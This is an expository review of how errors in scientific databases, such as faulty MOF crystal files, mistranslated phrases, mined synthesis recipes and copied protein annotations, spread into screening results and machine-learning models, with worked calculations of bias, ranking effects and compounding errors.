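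*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes a typical fault that was already in a structure's deposited file. Two water molecules attached to an yttrium atom are missing their four hydrogens. Water is neutral, but a bare oxygen counts as 2−, so the two oxygens add a charge of −4. To balance it, the yttrium would have to be 7+ instead of 3+, which is impossible because yttrium has only three electrons to give up.

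In the other structure, the cleaning software removed positively charged imidazolium ions from the pores, so the zinc appears to be 3+ instead of 2+. Older cleaning programs treated two atoms as bonded if they were close enough, kept the largest connected piece and deleted the rest. An ion that balances the framework's charge often sits loose in a pore, as solvent does. The programs had lists of ions to keep, but identified each ion by its number of atoms. If the ion was disordered, the file contained extra atoms and the count did not match the list.

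White and colleagues (2024), in *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows*, used this charge arithmetic to build MOSAEC, a program that flags any structure whose metals would need an impossible or very unlikely charge. They ran it on 14 databases containing more than 1.9 million structures, and it flagged over 40% of the structures in most of the databases. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *LitMOF*, give the overall share as 51%.

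*MOSAEC-DB* (Gibaldi, Kapeliukha and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of about 16,000 structures, in which the program was right 95% of the time when it flagged an error, but only about 85% of the time when it found none. The program misses faults in metals that can carry several charges. For example, if negative ions are missing around copper, copper(II) looks like copper(I), which is also common. If these rates held for all 14 databases, the true share of faulty structures would be 0.51 × 0.95 + 0.49 × 0.15, or about 56%.

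Other checks give lower figures. *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* reports severe errors in about 46% of the CoRE structures, based partly on comparing them by hand with the original publications. Jin, Jablonka and colleagues (2025), in *MOFChecker*, found significant errors in 38% of the 2014 version. An earlier study, *Identifying misbonded atoms in the 2019 CoRE metal–organic framework database*, checked for misplaced bonds and missing or overlapping atoms, and Chung and Lah put its result at about 25%. The checks cover different faults, and some rules also reject sound structures, including the well-known framework Cu-BTC. The 46% figure is probably the most trustworthy of these for CoRE because that check included reading the papers.

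### From damaged crystals to new ones

Researchers assemble hypothetical metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) on a computer, often by taking metal clusters from known structures and joining them with different linkers. If cleaning removed a structure's ions, a cluster taken from it has the wrong charge, and so does every hypothetical MOF built with that cluster. Jin and colleagues report that this has produced many charged frameworks that users assume are neutral.

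An error in one cluster can affect many structures. An early library contains 137,953 hypothetical structures built from only 102 building blocks. Even if each structure used just two blocks, the average block would appear in about 2,700 of them.

Most hypothetical databases built from CoRE clusters have error rates above 40%. But Chung and Lah also cite rates of 40% and 21% for two libraries whose clusters did not come from CoRE, so inherited faults cannot explain all the errors. The assembly software can also create impossible structures from sound parts, for instance by forcing a tetrahedral cluster into a square position. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require a comparison that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

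### Rechecking the winners

White's group also re-examined the best candidates from eight published screenings. According to Chung and Lah, 52% were chemically invalid. That is almost the same as the 51% for all entries, so it does not show that invalid structures tend to rank higher. An invalid structure can also deserve its ranking if the corrected version would perform well too.

Kim and colleagues tested this by running the same screening on faulty structures and on repaired versions of them. Their software had made the repairs by comparing the crystal files with the original papers. When people checked 1,000 of its results, they found 12 wrong. The screening looked for materials that could capture carbon dioxide directly from air, which have to bind CO₂ strongly and prefer it to water:

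| Number of MOFs out of 4,256 | Original structures | Repaired structures |
|---|---|---|
| Bind CO₂ strongly enough | 1,945 | 1,446 |
| Also prefer CO₂ to water | 192 | 282 |

Only 46 MOFs passed both tests in both versions. Screening the original files produced 146 false candidates and missed 236 good ones. Two unrelated lists of 192 and 282 MOFs would share about 13 by chance, so the faulty structures retained a little useful information.

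Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of just 0.056 between the binding strengths calculated from the two versions, and take it as a sign that the ranking has changed. The overlap between the candidate lists is better evidence, because this kind of correlation is sensitive to extreme values and some of the faulty structures gave absurd ones (97 were infinite). The conclusions held when the group repeated the screening with a different method of calculating energies, but both sides of the comparison are simulations, so they do not show how the materials would perform in the laboratory.

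All 4,256 structures in this test had needed repair, but a real database also contains sound ones. In Kim's main database, about 22% of the structures had needed repair. If sound structures qualify as often as the repaired ones did, screening the whole unrepaired database would produce a list in which about one candidate in eight is false and from which about one good material in five is missing. Both error rates would be higher for databases with more faults.

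Errors have been traced from damaged files to wrong shortlists in screening, but not into trained models. Chung and Lah argue that a model trained on hypothetical MOFs may learn to treat impossible charges as normal, and that a generative model may reproduce those charges in new structures that enter the next database. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that measures it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

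The best-known error of this kind is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not name a real technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper and commented on it in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then searched for the phrase and found more examples.

Magazinov also suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. The same kind of conversion error affects tables and text in extraction pipelines.

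Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, added a second possible origin for "vegetative electron microscopy". The phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A later correction supports this explanation, since the publisher MDPI replaced the phrase in one article with "scanning electron microscopy", which is a standard technique. Most of the papers that Magazinov found also had authors from Iran.

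Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. It persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

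That last step is an inference, because GPT-3 is also far larger than the two older models. Larger models memorise more rare text, so model size could also explain the result. The test also does not show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from a badly scanned article, the Iranian papers or both, because all of them existed before its release in 2020.

The evidence that models put the phrase into new papers is weaker still, and nobody has shown that a model supplied it to a particular author. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, and it had become more common in the 2020s. Language models may have introduced it into some of these papers. But the papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3, and later authors could have made the same translation error or copied the phrase from earlier papers.

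Publishers handled the phrase in different ways. Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024, citing problems with peer review, irrelevant references and odd wording. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although its paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. Anyone who had mined the paper before the correction would still have the old wording unless they checked for updates.

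### Mined recipes in a robot laboratory

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the products with X-rays. Two models trained on data that the laboratory had mined from papers proposed synthesis recipes. One found known materials similar to each target and used them to suggest starting powders, and the other suggested the heating temperature. The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, and the researchers reported that it made 41 of them, 35 with recipes that the models had proposed.

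The route that recipes take from published papers to the furnace is documented, as are the errors in the recipe collection. A connection between a particular wrong record and a particular bad suggestion has not been established. Researchers could test for one by retraining the models on corrected recipes and seeing which suggestions change.

The effect may be modest. The A-Lab tried several recipes for most targets, so one bad suggestion might waste only a furnace run. Many reactions would also tolerate the typical temperature error in the recipes, though wrong starting powders could do more harm. The laboratory's builders blamed its failures mainly on slow reactions and on ingredients that evaporated, but they did not audit the training data for each failed target, so the failures do not show whether the effect was modest.

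The public dispute about the A-Lab concerns a different problem. In 2024, the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, with several colleagues, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions at random, whereas the predictions had assigned each element its own position.

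If the critics are right, the A-Lab misidentified its products and would have done so even if every mined recipe had been perfect. The dispute is therefore not evidence that extraction errors caused harm. But the 2023 paper could still introduce errors into later databases, because a pipeline that mined it accurately would copy the reported successes into a new set of recipes.

### Fabricated papers as input

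An extraction pipeline processes an invented measurement like any other. Companies known as paper mills sell fake papers to researchers who need publications, and many of these papers reuse existing text. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) explains that the mills run copied text through paraphrasing software to avoid plagiarism checks, and that the software mangles technical terms. The paper reports "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest" and "herbal Language Processing" for "natural language processing".

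Such phrases make some fakes easy to find. The Problematic Paper Screener, built by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million publications every week for these phrases and other signs of bogus text. Cabanac writes in *Problematic Paper Screener* that the tool has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions.

Estimates of the number of fake papers vary enormously with what counts as fake. Cabanac (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, cites a rate of 4.29 per million for meaningless papers randomly generated by software. At that rate, the 229,061 articles that Huang and Cole downloaded for their battery database would include about one. Retraction Watch refers to hundreds of thousands of fake papers. Even 200,000 among 130 million would be 0.15%, which would average about 350 in a collection the size of Huang and Cole's. Fakes are spread unevenly across fields and publishers, so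 a real collection could contain far more or far fewer.

Writing by language models is a more widespread but separate issue. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes an estimate that at least 60,000 papers, slightly over 1% of a year's output, show signs of chatbot writing. The estimate is based on words that chatbots favour, such as "meticulous" and "intricate". Many of the researchers may have only wanted help with their English. The quality of the prose doesn't show whether a reported measurement is real.

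These figures make it likely that large mined databases contain some records from fabricated papers, but they don't link any particular fake paper to a database record. Anyone with a database's list of source articles could start by comparing it with lists of retracted and flagged papers, though this would miss undetected fakes.

Copied papers could also cause errors in systems that use repetition as a sign of reliability, as INDRA does for biomedical claims. If a paper mill reuses one result in ten papers, the software may count ten mentions of it, and the different wording would make the papers look independent.

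### How common these chains are

People discovered most of these errors through an obvious trace, such as a nonsense phrase or yttrium with a charge of 7+. Researchers found the conductivity error only because they went back to the original plot while rebuilding a database. A conductivity that was wrong by 20%, or a plausible but incorrect starting powder, would probably have gone unnoticed. Published cases therefore overrepresent the conspicuous errors among those that spread, and nobody knows how many records went through the same steps without harm.

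Charge must balance in every metal-organic framework (MOF) crystal, so a program can check millions of structures for errors without consulting the source papers. No such rule gives the correct conductivity of a new electrolyte or the correct temperature for a synthesis. In protein databases, researchers can sometimes count errors by following a label from one entry to the next.

To estimate how often this happens in other data, researchers would have to draw records at random, check each against its source, and trace the wrong ones into every model that used them. They could do this only if model builders published exactly which records they trained on. Snoswell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and many other developers do not disclose their training data in detail, so outsiders cannot trace errors into commercial language models this way.

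## How errors bias a model and build up over generations

Calculating the combined effect of thousands of wrong records on a model is easier than tracing the effect of one. The calculation requires assumptions about how common the errors are, how large they are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

### When random errors average out

Most models that predict a number are trained by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the recorded values. With unlimited data, the best prediction for an input is the average of the values recorded for it, so the prediction is right if the errors in those values average zero. With limited data, this noise makes the prediction less precise, but four times as many records halve its typical error.

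Independent errors can still have a nonzero average. Suppose 2.5% of conductivities are ten times too high and 2.5% are ten times too low. These errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but on the original scale the average becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.025 × 10 + 0.025 × 0.1 ≈ 1.20 times the true value, because an upward error adds nine times the true value while a downward error removes only nine tenths of it.

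Hallucinated values, and values taken from the wrong material, cause a different bias. They often look typical for the property, so they pull every prediction towards the middle. If a share p of the records hold random but typical values, the model learns

(1 − p) × (true log value) + p × (average log value)

With p = 15%, a material whose true value is two decades (factors of ten) above average appears only 1.7 decades above it, at about half its true value. Collecting more records of the same quality reduces the model's uncertainty but leaves this error in place.

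The effect of errors in yes-or-no labels depends on whether they go both ways. If 20% of labels flip at random, drugs of a type that works 90% of the time will appear to work 74% of the time. The model becomes less confident but still answers yes. If software instead misses 20% of negations and never wrongly adds one, drugs of a type that works 40% of the time will appear to work 52% of the time (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60), and the model's answer changes from no to yes.

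Averaging also requires several records of similar materials. If a material appears in only one paper, its value can be averaged only with those of its chemical neighbours, and a sufficiently flexible model can fit a wrong value exactly. Manoj and colleagues point out that such a model memorises the error, which then distorts its predictions for those neighbours.

### Errors in the inputs, and shared errors

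Random noise in the inputs does not cancel even in the simplest model. Take a straight line that relates a ceramic's strength to its firing temperature, with true slope β. If the recorded temperatures contain independent errors, least squares gives on average

fitted slope = β × (variance of true temperatures) / (variance of true temperatures + variance of errors)

Random errors in the extracted temperatures spread the points horizontally without changing the strengths, so the fitted line is flatter. If the true temperatures have a standard deviation of 200 °C and the errors have one of 100 °C, the slope is multiplied by 200²/(200² + 100²) = 0.8. A true gain of 10 MPa per 100 °C then appears as 8 MPa, no matter how many papers the software processes.

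The flattened line is still the best line for predicting strength from equally noisy temperatures. But its predictions will be off for a chemist who sets the furnace precisely, and it understates how much temperature matters. In a model with several inputs, a correlated input such as firing time can also pick up some of temperature's effect and look more important than it is.

Systematic errors in the target values contribute a part of the expected squared error that more data cannot reduce, the b² in the earlier formula b² + s²/n. This term can matter even with few records. If 5% of records are ten times too high and the rest scatter by 0.043 decades (about 10%), the average log value is too high by b = 0.05 decades, or 12%, and the standard deviation of a single record is s = 0.22 decades. The two terms are equal at 20 records, and by 2,000 the bias makes up 99% of the expected squared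 error.

A bias that multiplies every value by the same factor doesn't change how the materials rank, but mined data are more likely to contain a bias that affects one group of papers, such as those from a journal with unusual table headings. If the software misreads S/m as S/cm only in papers on one family of electrolytes, the model learns to predict conductivities 100 times too high for that family. Testing the model on other records from the same database won't reveal the mistake, because the test values contain it too.

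### The weight of one large error

Squaring the errors gives large ones a disproportionate influence. A value that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 is off by three decades (factors of ten) and adds 3² = 9 to the loss, the total that training minimises. In Manoj and colleagues' synthetic dataset, clean records scatter by about 0.043 decades, so each adds 0.043² ≈ 0.0018. The wrong value therefore counts as much as about 5,000 clean records.

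That number is too high as a measure of how far the error moves the model. During training, a record's pull on the model is proportional to its residual (the difference between the recorded and predicted values), not its square, so the wrong value pulls as hard as about 3/0.043 ≈ 70 clean records. Both ratios depend on how well the model fits. If its typical residual were 0.2 decades, which is plausible for a property that composition only partly explains, the error would count as much as 225 clean records in the loss and 15 in the pull.

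Such an error mostly affects predictions for similar records. One among 1,000 records raises their average by 0.003 decades, or less than 1%. But many models, such as decision trees, divide the data into small groups of similar records and predict each group's average. In a group of ten, the same error raises the prediction by 0.3 decades, a factor of two.

Upward errors do far more harm when a model is fitted on the original scale instead of the logarithmic one. A value 1,000 times too high is off by 999 times the true value, while a clean record is off by about a tenth of its true value, so the bad value pulls on the fit about as hard as 10,000 clean records. A value 1,000 times too low is off by slightly less than the true value, so it pulls only about as hard as ten clean records.

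Other loss functions limit this influence. Minimising the absolute error gives every record the same influence and trains the model to predict the median. In the example with 5% of values ten times too high, the median moves by only 0.003 decades, compared with 0.05 for the mean. The Huber loss applies squared error to small residuals and absolute error to large ones. Neither loss distinguishes wrong values from correct but unusual ones, as Manoj and colleagues note, so both also reduce the influence of a truly exceptional material.

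### Why rankings collect errors

People who search a database for the best material look only at its highest values, where errors can be far more common than in the data as a whole. If the true log₁₀ values of a property follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5% of the records, at random, are ten times too high, then about 72% of the records more than 1.25 decades above the true mean are wrong.

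For a correct record, this cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.62% of correct records exceed it. The wrong records have all moved up by one decade, so for them the cut-off is only 0.25 decades, or half a standard deviation, above the centre of their distribution. About 31% exceed it. The share of errors above the cut-off is therefore

(0.05 × 0.309) / (0.05 × 0.309 + 0.95 × 0.0062) ≈ 72%

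In a database of 10,000 records, the numbers look like this:

| Cut-off above the true mean | Correct records above it | Errors above it | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 decades | 4,750 | 489 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1,507 | 421 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 216 | 250 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 59 | 154 | 72% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 79 | 86% |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 11 | 97% |

A more selective search returns a list with a larger share of errors. Even if only 1% of records were ten times too high, they would make up a third of those above a cut-off of 1.25 decades. This can happen even when the errors go in both directions. If half the wrong values were ten times too high and half ten times too low, they would cancel in an average of the logarithms but still account for 57% of the values above the cut-off.

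Smaller errors matter much less. If the erroneous 5% were only double their true values, they would make up 20% of the top group. If they were random values typical of the property, they would make up 5%, as they do everywhere else. This may be why invalid crystal structures were no more common among the winners of eight published screenings than in the databases as a whole. The superconductor database that Lu audited better fits the pattern of inflated values, since calculated transition temperatures become more common towards the top.

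Picking the material with the highest recorded value introduces bias even when the data contain no gross mistakes. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to have a positive error, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. If 100 materials were identical and their measurements scattered by 0.043 decades, the one with the highest measurement would on average appear 28% better than it is. If true values were spread by 0.5 decades and measurement noise were 0.25 decades, a material recorded at 1.25 decades above the mean would on average have a true value only 1.0 decade above it, so the recorded value would be too high by a factor of 1.8.

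Manoj and colleagues apply the idea to models that search for new materials. Maximising the predictions of a model trained on wrong values leads back to those values, and the model can assign high confidence to the result. In their simulations, errors were heavily over-represented among the highest values, though less so than in the table above when 5% of records were wrong, because the simulations mixed several kinds of error.

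### Errors inferred from other errors

The errors discussed so far each enter the data once. Some databases also infer new entries from existing ones, so an old error can produce new ones.

Let a share f of the entries in each generation of a database be inferred from entries in the previous generation, and let the rest come from papers with error rate e. Each inference has a probability h of going wrong even when its source is right. If q is the current error rate, an inferred entry is right only if its source was right and the inference worked, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − h). The error rate in the next generation is therefore

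q(next) = (1 − f)e + f[1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)] = (1 − f)e + fh + f(1 − h)q

The rate stops changing when q(next) = q. Solving for q gives

q = [(1 − f)e + fh] / [1 − f(1 − h)]

With f = 0.8 and e = h = 0.05, this is 0.05/0.24 ≈ 21%, about four times the error rate of any single step. The rate is higher because, when 80% of entries are inferred, the average entry rests on one extraction and four inferences, and each of these steps can introduce an error.

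With both error rates still at 5%, the outcome depends strongly on the share of inferred entries:

| Share inferred | Steady error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

If each generation of the database replaces the last, an error rate that starts at 5% rises to 8.8%, 11.7% and 13.9% over the next three generations. If new entries are added to the old ones instead, the error rate approaches the same limit much more slowly. The database has to grow about 18-fold before its error rate reaches 13%, halfway from 5% to the limit.

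With 80% of entries inferred, the formula gives a larger benefit from better inference than from better extraction. Reducing inference errors from 5% to 1% would lower the steady error rate from 21% to 9%, while perfect extraction would lower it only to 17%. If inference added no errors of its own (h = 0), the rate would stay at 5%. Copying would then increase the number of wrong entries but not their share, though it would make them agree with one another.

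Three assumptions raise the steady error rate that the formula gives: that nobody corrects entries, that a wrong source never leads to a right answer by luck, and that inferences draw on all entries equally. If curators fixed a fifth of the wrong entries in every generation, the rate would fall to 10%. If software inferred only from entries that came directly from papers, it would fall to 9%, because no chain could be longer than one inference. The formula also keeps f, e and h constant, which could lower or raise the rate. Inference probably becomes less reliable as a database expands into less-studied materials or organisms.

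### Transitive annotation in protein databases

Biologists have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Sequencing a protein's gene is cheaper than testing what the protein does, so software usually copies the description, or annotation, of a similar protein. Copying an annotation that was itself inferred is called transitive annotation.

In UniProt, the central protein database, curators review the Swiss-Prot section and software annotates the much larger TrEMBL section. In January 2026, Swiss-Prot had 574,627 of the 203 million entries, or 0.3%, according to the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ, 2026). UniProt has since been removing tens of millions of entries, but *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) describes the purpose mainly as reducing redundancy. More than 99% of the remaining entries would still be unreviewed.

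*Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) cites a more direct measure of inference. In 2017, only about 7,000 of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with an EC number, a code for the reaction that an enzyme speeds up, had that number because of an experiment, so f is about 0.97. With 5% errors at each step, the formula would give a steady error rate of 62%. If every inference started directly from an experiment, the rate would be only 10%. Estimating the error rate therefore requires the length of the inference chains as well as the share of inferred entries.

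*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes et al., 2009) checked the annotations of 37 well-studied enzyme families against known sequence patterns and the parts of each protein needed for its reaction. In three databases that relied mainly on software or copied its annotations, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across six groups of related families. In Swiss-Prot, they were close to zero for most families. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR, one of the three databases, were overpredictions, in which the annotation named a more specific function than the evidence supported. Inference errors thus tend to be too specific, and adding more sequences will not average them out.

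The share of each year's new NR sequences with wrong annotations rose from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Compounding could explain the rise, and Schnoes and colleagues found signs that errors had spread from earlier entries. But the rise could also have happened because researchers began to rely more on software or to sequence less familiar organisms. The 37 families are also not a random sample of proteins. Many have close relatives that carry out different reactions, which makes copying annotations by similarity especially risky.

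A later laboratory test found a similar problem in a single class of enzymes. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, screened 122 representative proteins and inferred that at least 78% of the class was annotated with the wrong function. According to *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, they estimated that the misannotated share later rose to at least 87%.

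Inference can also have a much higher error rate than the 5% assumed above. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* estimates that 49% of the gene-function labels that curators inferred from similar sequences are wrong, compared with 13–18% of other labels. If about 15% of the source labels were wrong, h would have to be about 40% to produce the 49%. Newer software still has this problem. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* reports that models tested on more than 450 uncharacterised *E. coli* proteins mostly failed to predict new functions and made basic logical errors that human annotators avoid.

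Database entries sometimes contain visible evidence of a chain of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries that contain the misspelling "Putaitve". In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) tracked whole sentences through successive UniProt releases and found 8,355 that stayed in other entries after curators had removed them from the entry where they first appeared. In one case, curators withdrew the claim that a protein might help make lipopolysaccharides, a component of bacterial cell walls, but the copy in another entry remained for three more years.

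Of 65 such leftovers that Bell and colleagues examined, 16 were erroneous, 20 were accurate, 11 differed only in wording or format, and the rest were unclear or too widespread to check. Correcting an entry does not correct its copies unless the database records where they came from. Corrections may also be rare. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the sequences they had found to be misannotated, 96% still had the same annotation.

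Gilks, Audit and colleagues extended their 2002 probability model of copied annotations to databases with several levels of quality in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005). *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* cites an analysis suggesting that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow. The number of wrong entries can grow exponentially for as long as the database does, but their share of the database cannot, and under the simple formula it levels off.

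Pop and colleagues concede that the early warnings may look overstated in hindsight. Biologists made great progress with these databases, perhaps because errors cancelled out or because follow-up experiments caught the important ones. But those experiments cost money, and few researchers have tried to measure the errors systematically.

### Models trained on model output

Generative models, which produce new text, images or data resembling their training set, can develop a related problem called model collapse. If each model trains on the output of the one before, rare cases disappear and the output becomes more uniform. *Context Collapse* (2026) traces this finding to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who described the loss as irreversible.

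Suppose, for example, that 1% of a dataset belongs to a rare type. The first model trains on 100 random samples from the dataset, and each later model trains on 100 samples from the model before it. The chance that the first 100 samples contain none of the rare type is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. If that happens, the first model cannot produce the type, so every later model lacks it too, even if every individual sample is correct.

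Keeping the original data limits how much error builds up. One example is estimating an average from n records with standard deviation s, generating n new records around the estimate, and repeating. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds a new error with variance s²/n, and the total variance after T rounds is about Ts²/n, as long as T is much smaller than n. If the new records are added to the old ones instead, the error added in round t affects only 1/t of the collection. The total variance is then (s²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65 s²/n.

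Broader research supports this, with conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only if the models meet certain mathematical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that received 90% fresh data in every generation stayed stable. Similarly, in the formula for inferred entries, the error rate rises only from 5% to 5.5% when 10% of entries are inferred.

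A little real data can keep a model's drift within limits. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% changes the qualitative picture. This is compatible with a proof cited in *Context Collapse* that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, because the proof concerns a minimum error, set by biased data, that more training data will not lower. Limiting drift does not guarantee a useful model. In the table above, 1% of fresh entries keeps the error rate from reaching 100%, but the rate still settles at 84%.

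Accumulation also protects a database of inferred labels less well than it protects the average in the example. Errors in the average fall on both sides of the true value in different rounds and can cancel, but wrong labels have no opposite errors to cancel them. Keeping the original data therefore slows the decline in accuracy but sets no lower limit on it. If a database starts with 95% correct entries, keeps them all, and then grows 1,000-fold by inference alone with h = 5%, the share of correct entries falls to about 67%.

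For most databases mined from papers, f is probably still small, because each record comes from a publication rather than from another record. It grows when builders fill gaps with predictions, or when software extracts predictions from papers and stores them as measurements. In structural biology, Pop and colleagues report that the Protein Data Bank now contains five times as many structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as experimental ones. Anyone training a model can exclude predictions that are labelled. But Pop and colleagues know of no software that can recognise computer-generated data without a label, so databases depend on submitters to say how they obtained their data.

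## Experiments on models trained with faulty data

The calculations above depend on assumed error rates and sizes, but several groups have trained models and measured the effects of faulty data. Some trained the same model on different datasets for one property. These datasets contain real extraction errors, but they also differ in size and content. Others added known errors to clean data, which isolates their effect but usually requires an invented dataset.

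### One model, five band-gap datasets

In *Accurate Prediction of Experimental Band Gaps from Large Language Model-Based Data Extraction*, Yang, Li and colleagues at Google (2023) used GPT-4 to re-extract band gaps from the sentences behind an existing database, which another group had built with ChemDataExtractor and released with the source sentence for each value. On 100 random sentences annotated by people, ChemDataExtractor produced no wrong records for 81% of the sentences, compared with 99% for GPT-4. Of the 93 sentences that contained a band gap, ChemDataExtractor recovered everything from 72%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

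The researchers then trained the same neural network on each version, on a human-curated set and on two others. They tested every model on the same 210 materials, which appear in all the source datasets and which they had kept out of training. Some of these materials have different band gaps in different datasets, so the team scored each model twice, once against GPT-4's values and once against the human-curated ones. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of a model's mistakes, in electronvolts:

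| Training data | Materials | Cross-validation | Shared test, GPT-4's values | Shared test, curated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDataExtractor | 4,871 | 0.798 | 0.700 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4 | 2,733 | 0.671 | 0.592 | 0.714 |
| Human-curated | 2,152 | 0.405 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4 and human-curated | 4,495 | 0.550 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| Materials Project (calculated) | 30,834 | 0.434 | 1.105 | 1.205 |

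When tested against human-curated values, training on GPT-4's extracted data gave an error 17% lower than training on ChemDataExtractor's, with little more than half as many materials. GPT-4's data also gave better results than the human-curated training data, even though the test values came from the same human-curated collection. Combining the GPT-4 and curated data gave the best result, 19% better than the curated data alone.

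The reason is partly better extraction and partly filtering. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check that each value belonged to a pure, bulk single crystal and had not been calculated, and they dropped the records that failed. The older database had no such filter. Its more than 500 band gap entries for gallium nitride have a standard deviation of 1.17 eV. Many of these could be correct, because doping a semiconductor or making it into nanoparticles changes its band gap.

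None of the five datasets combines GPT-4's extraction with the old selection of materials, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The filter may have caused much of the difference. Only 52% of the compositions in both extracted datasets had band gaps within 0.1 eV of each other, which is a lot of disagreement for two tools that differed in accuracy on about one sentence in five. In the annotated sample, the filter caught only 41 of the 63 records that did not describe a pure bulk crystal.

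The advantage over human-curated data, 0.058 eV, is also small for a test of this size. If the errors on individual materials scatter by about 0.7 eV, the average over 210 materials is uncertain by about 0.7/√210 ≈ 0.05 eV. Testing both models on the same materials makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this, but chance could still explain a good part of the advantage.

The cross-validation column is a poor guide to the quality of the training data. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly hold back part of a dataset and test the model on it. The model trained on Materials Project data scored well in cross-validation but worst on the shared test, because the standard quantum-mechanical calculations tend to underestimate band gaps and a model can learn to reproduce those underestimates very well.

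### The apparent factor of two

Gilligan and colleagues seem to have found that models trained on machine-extracted data were less accurate than models trained on curated data. They used their BERT-based pipeline, BERT-PSIE, to extract Curie temperatures and band gaps, then trained random forests on the extracted data to predict both properties from chemical composition. For Curie temperatures, the mean absolute error was 126 K, compared with 57 K for a published model trained on curated data. For band gaps, it was 0.62 eV, compared with 0.33 eV for the best model trained on the curated benchmark.

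These pairs of numbers come from different tests. The data for the curated Curie-temperature model had been balanced by adding materials with no magnetic order and removing some alloys. The BERT-PSIE records probably include some transition temperatures of antiferromagnets, a different class of magnetic material. Gilligan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra curation may explain part of the gap.

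The band-gap comparison has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that 53% of the materials in the curated benchmark are metals, which have a band gap of zero. Their network had an error of 0.343 eV on the full benchmark and 0.405 eV once they removed the metals. On their 210 shared materials, training on the same curated data gave an error of 0.772 eV. Changing the test materials can therefore nearly double a model's error even when the training data and the source of the reference values stay the same, so a twofold difference between separate tests is weak evidence about extraction errors.

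Gilligan and colleagues also compared several extracted datasets on the same test materials, which is more informative. Besides the full pipeline, they tried keeping only sentences with one compound and one temperature. At the other extreme, they stored every possible pairing, so that a sentence with two compounds and two temperatures produced four records. The table gives the error of the stored values, for 262 compounds that also appear in a curated database, and the error of models trained on them, for 2,623 other compounds:

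| Curie-temperature dataset | Entries | Error of stored values | Error of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compound and one temperature per sentence | 1,858 | 51 K | 128 K |
| BERT-PSIE | 3,518 | 50 K | 126 K |
| Every possible pairing | 4,308 | 52 K | 134 K |
| ChemDataExtractor | 4,289 | 48 K | 123 K |
| BERT-PSIE and ChemDataExtractor merged | 7,052 | 38 K | 118 K |

Storing every pairing added 790 entries, most of them probably wrong, but raised the model's error by only 6%. For band gaps, the same change raised the error from 0.62 to 0.63 eV.

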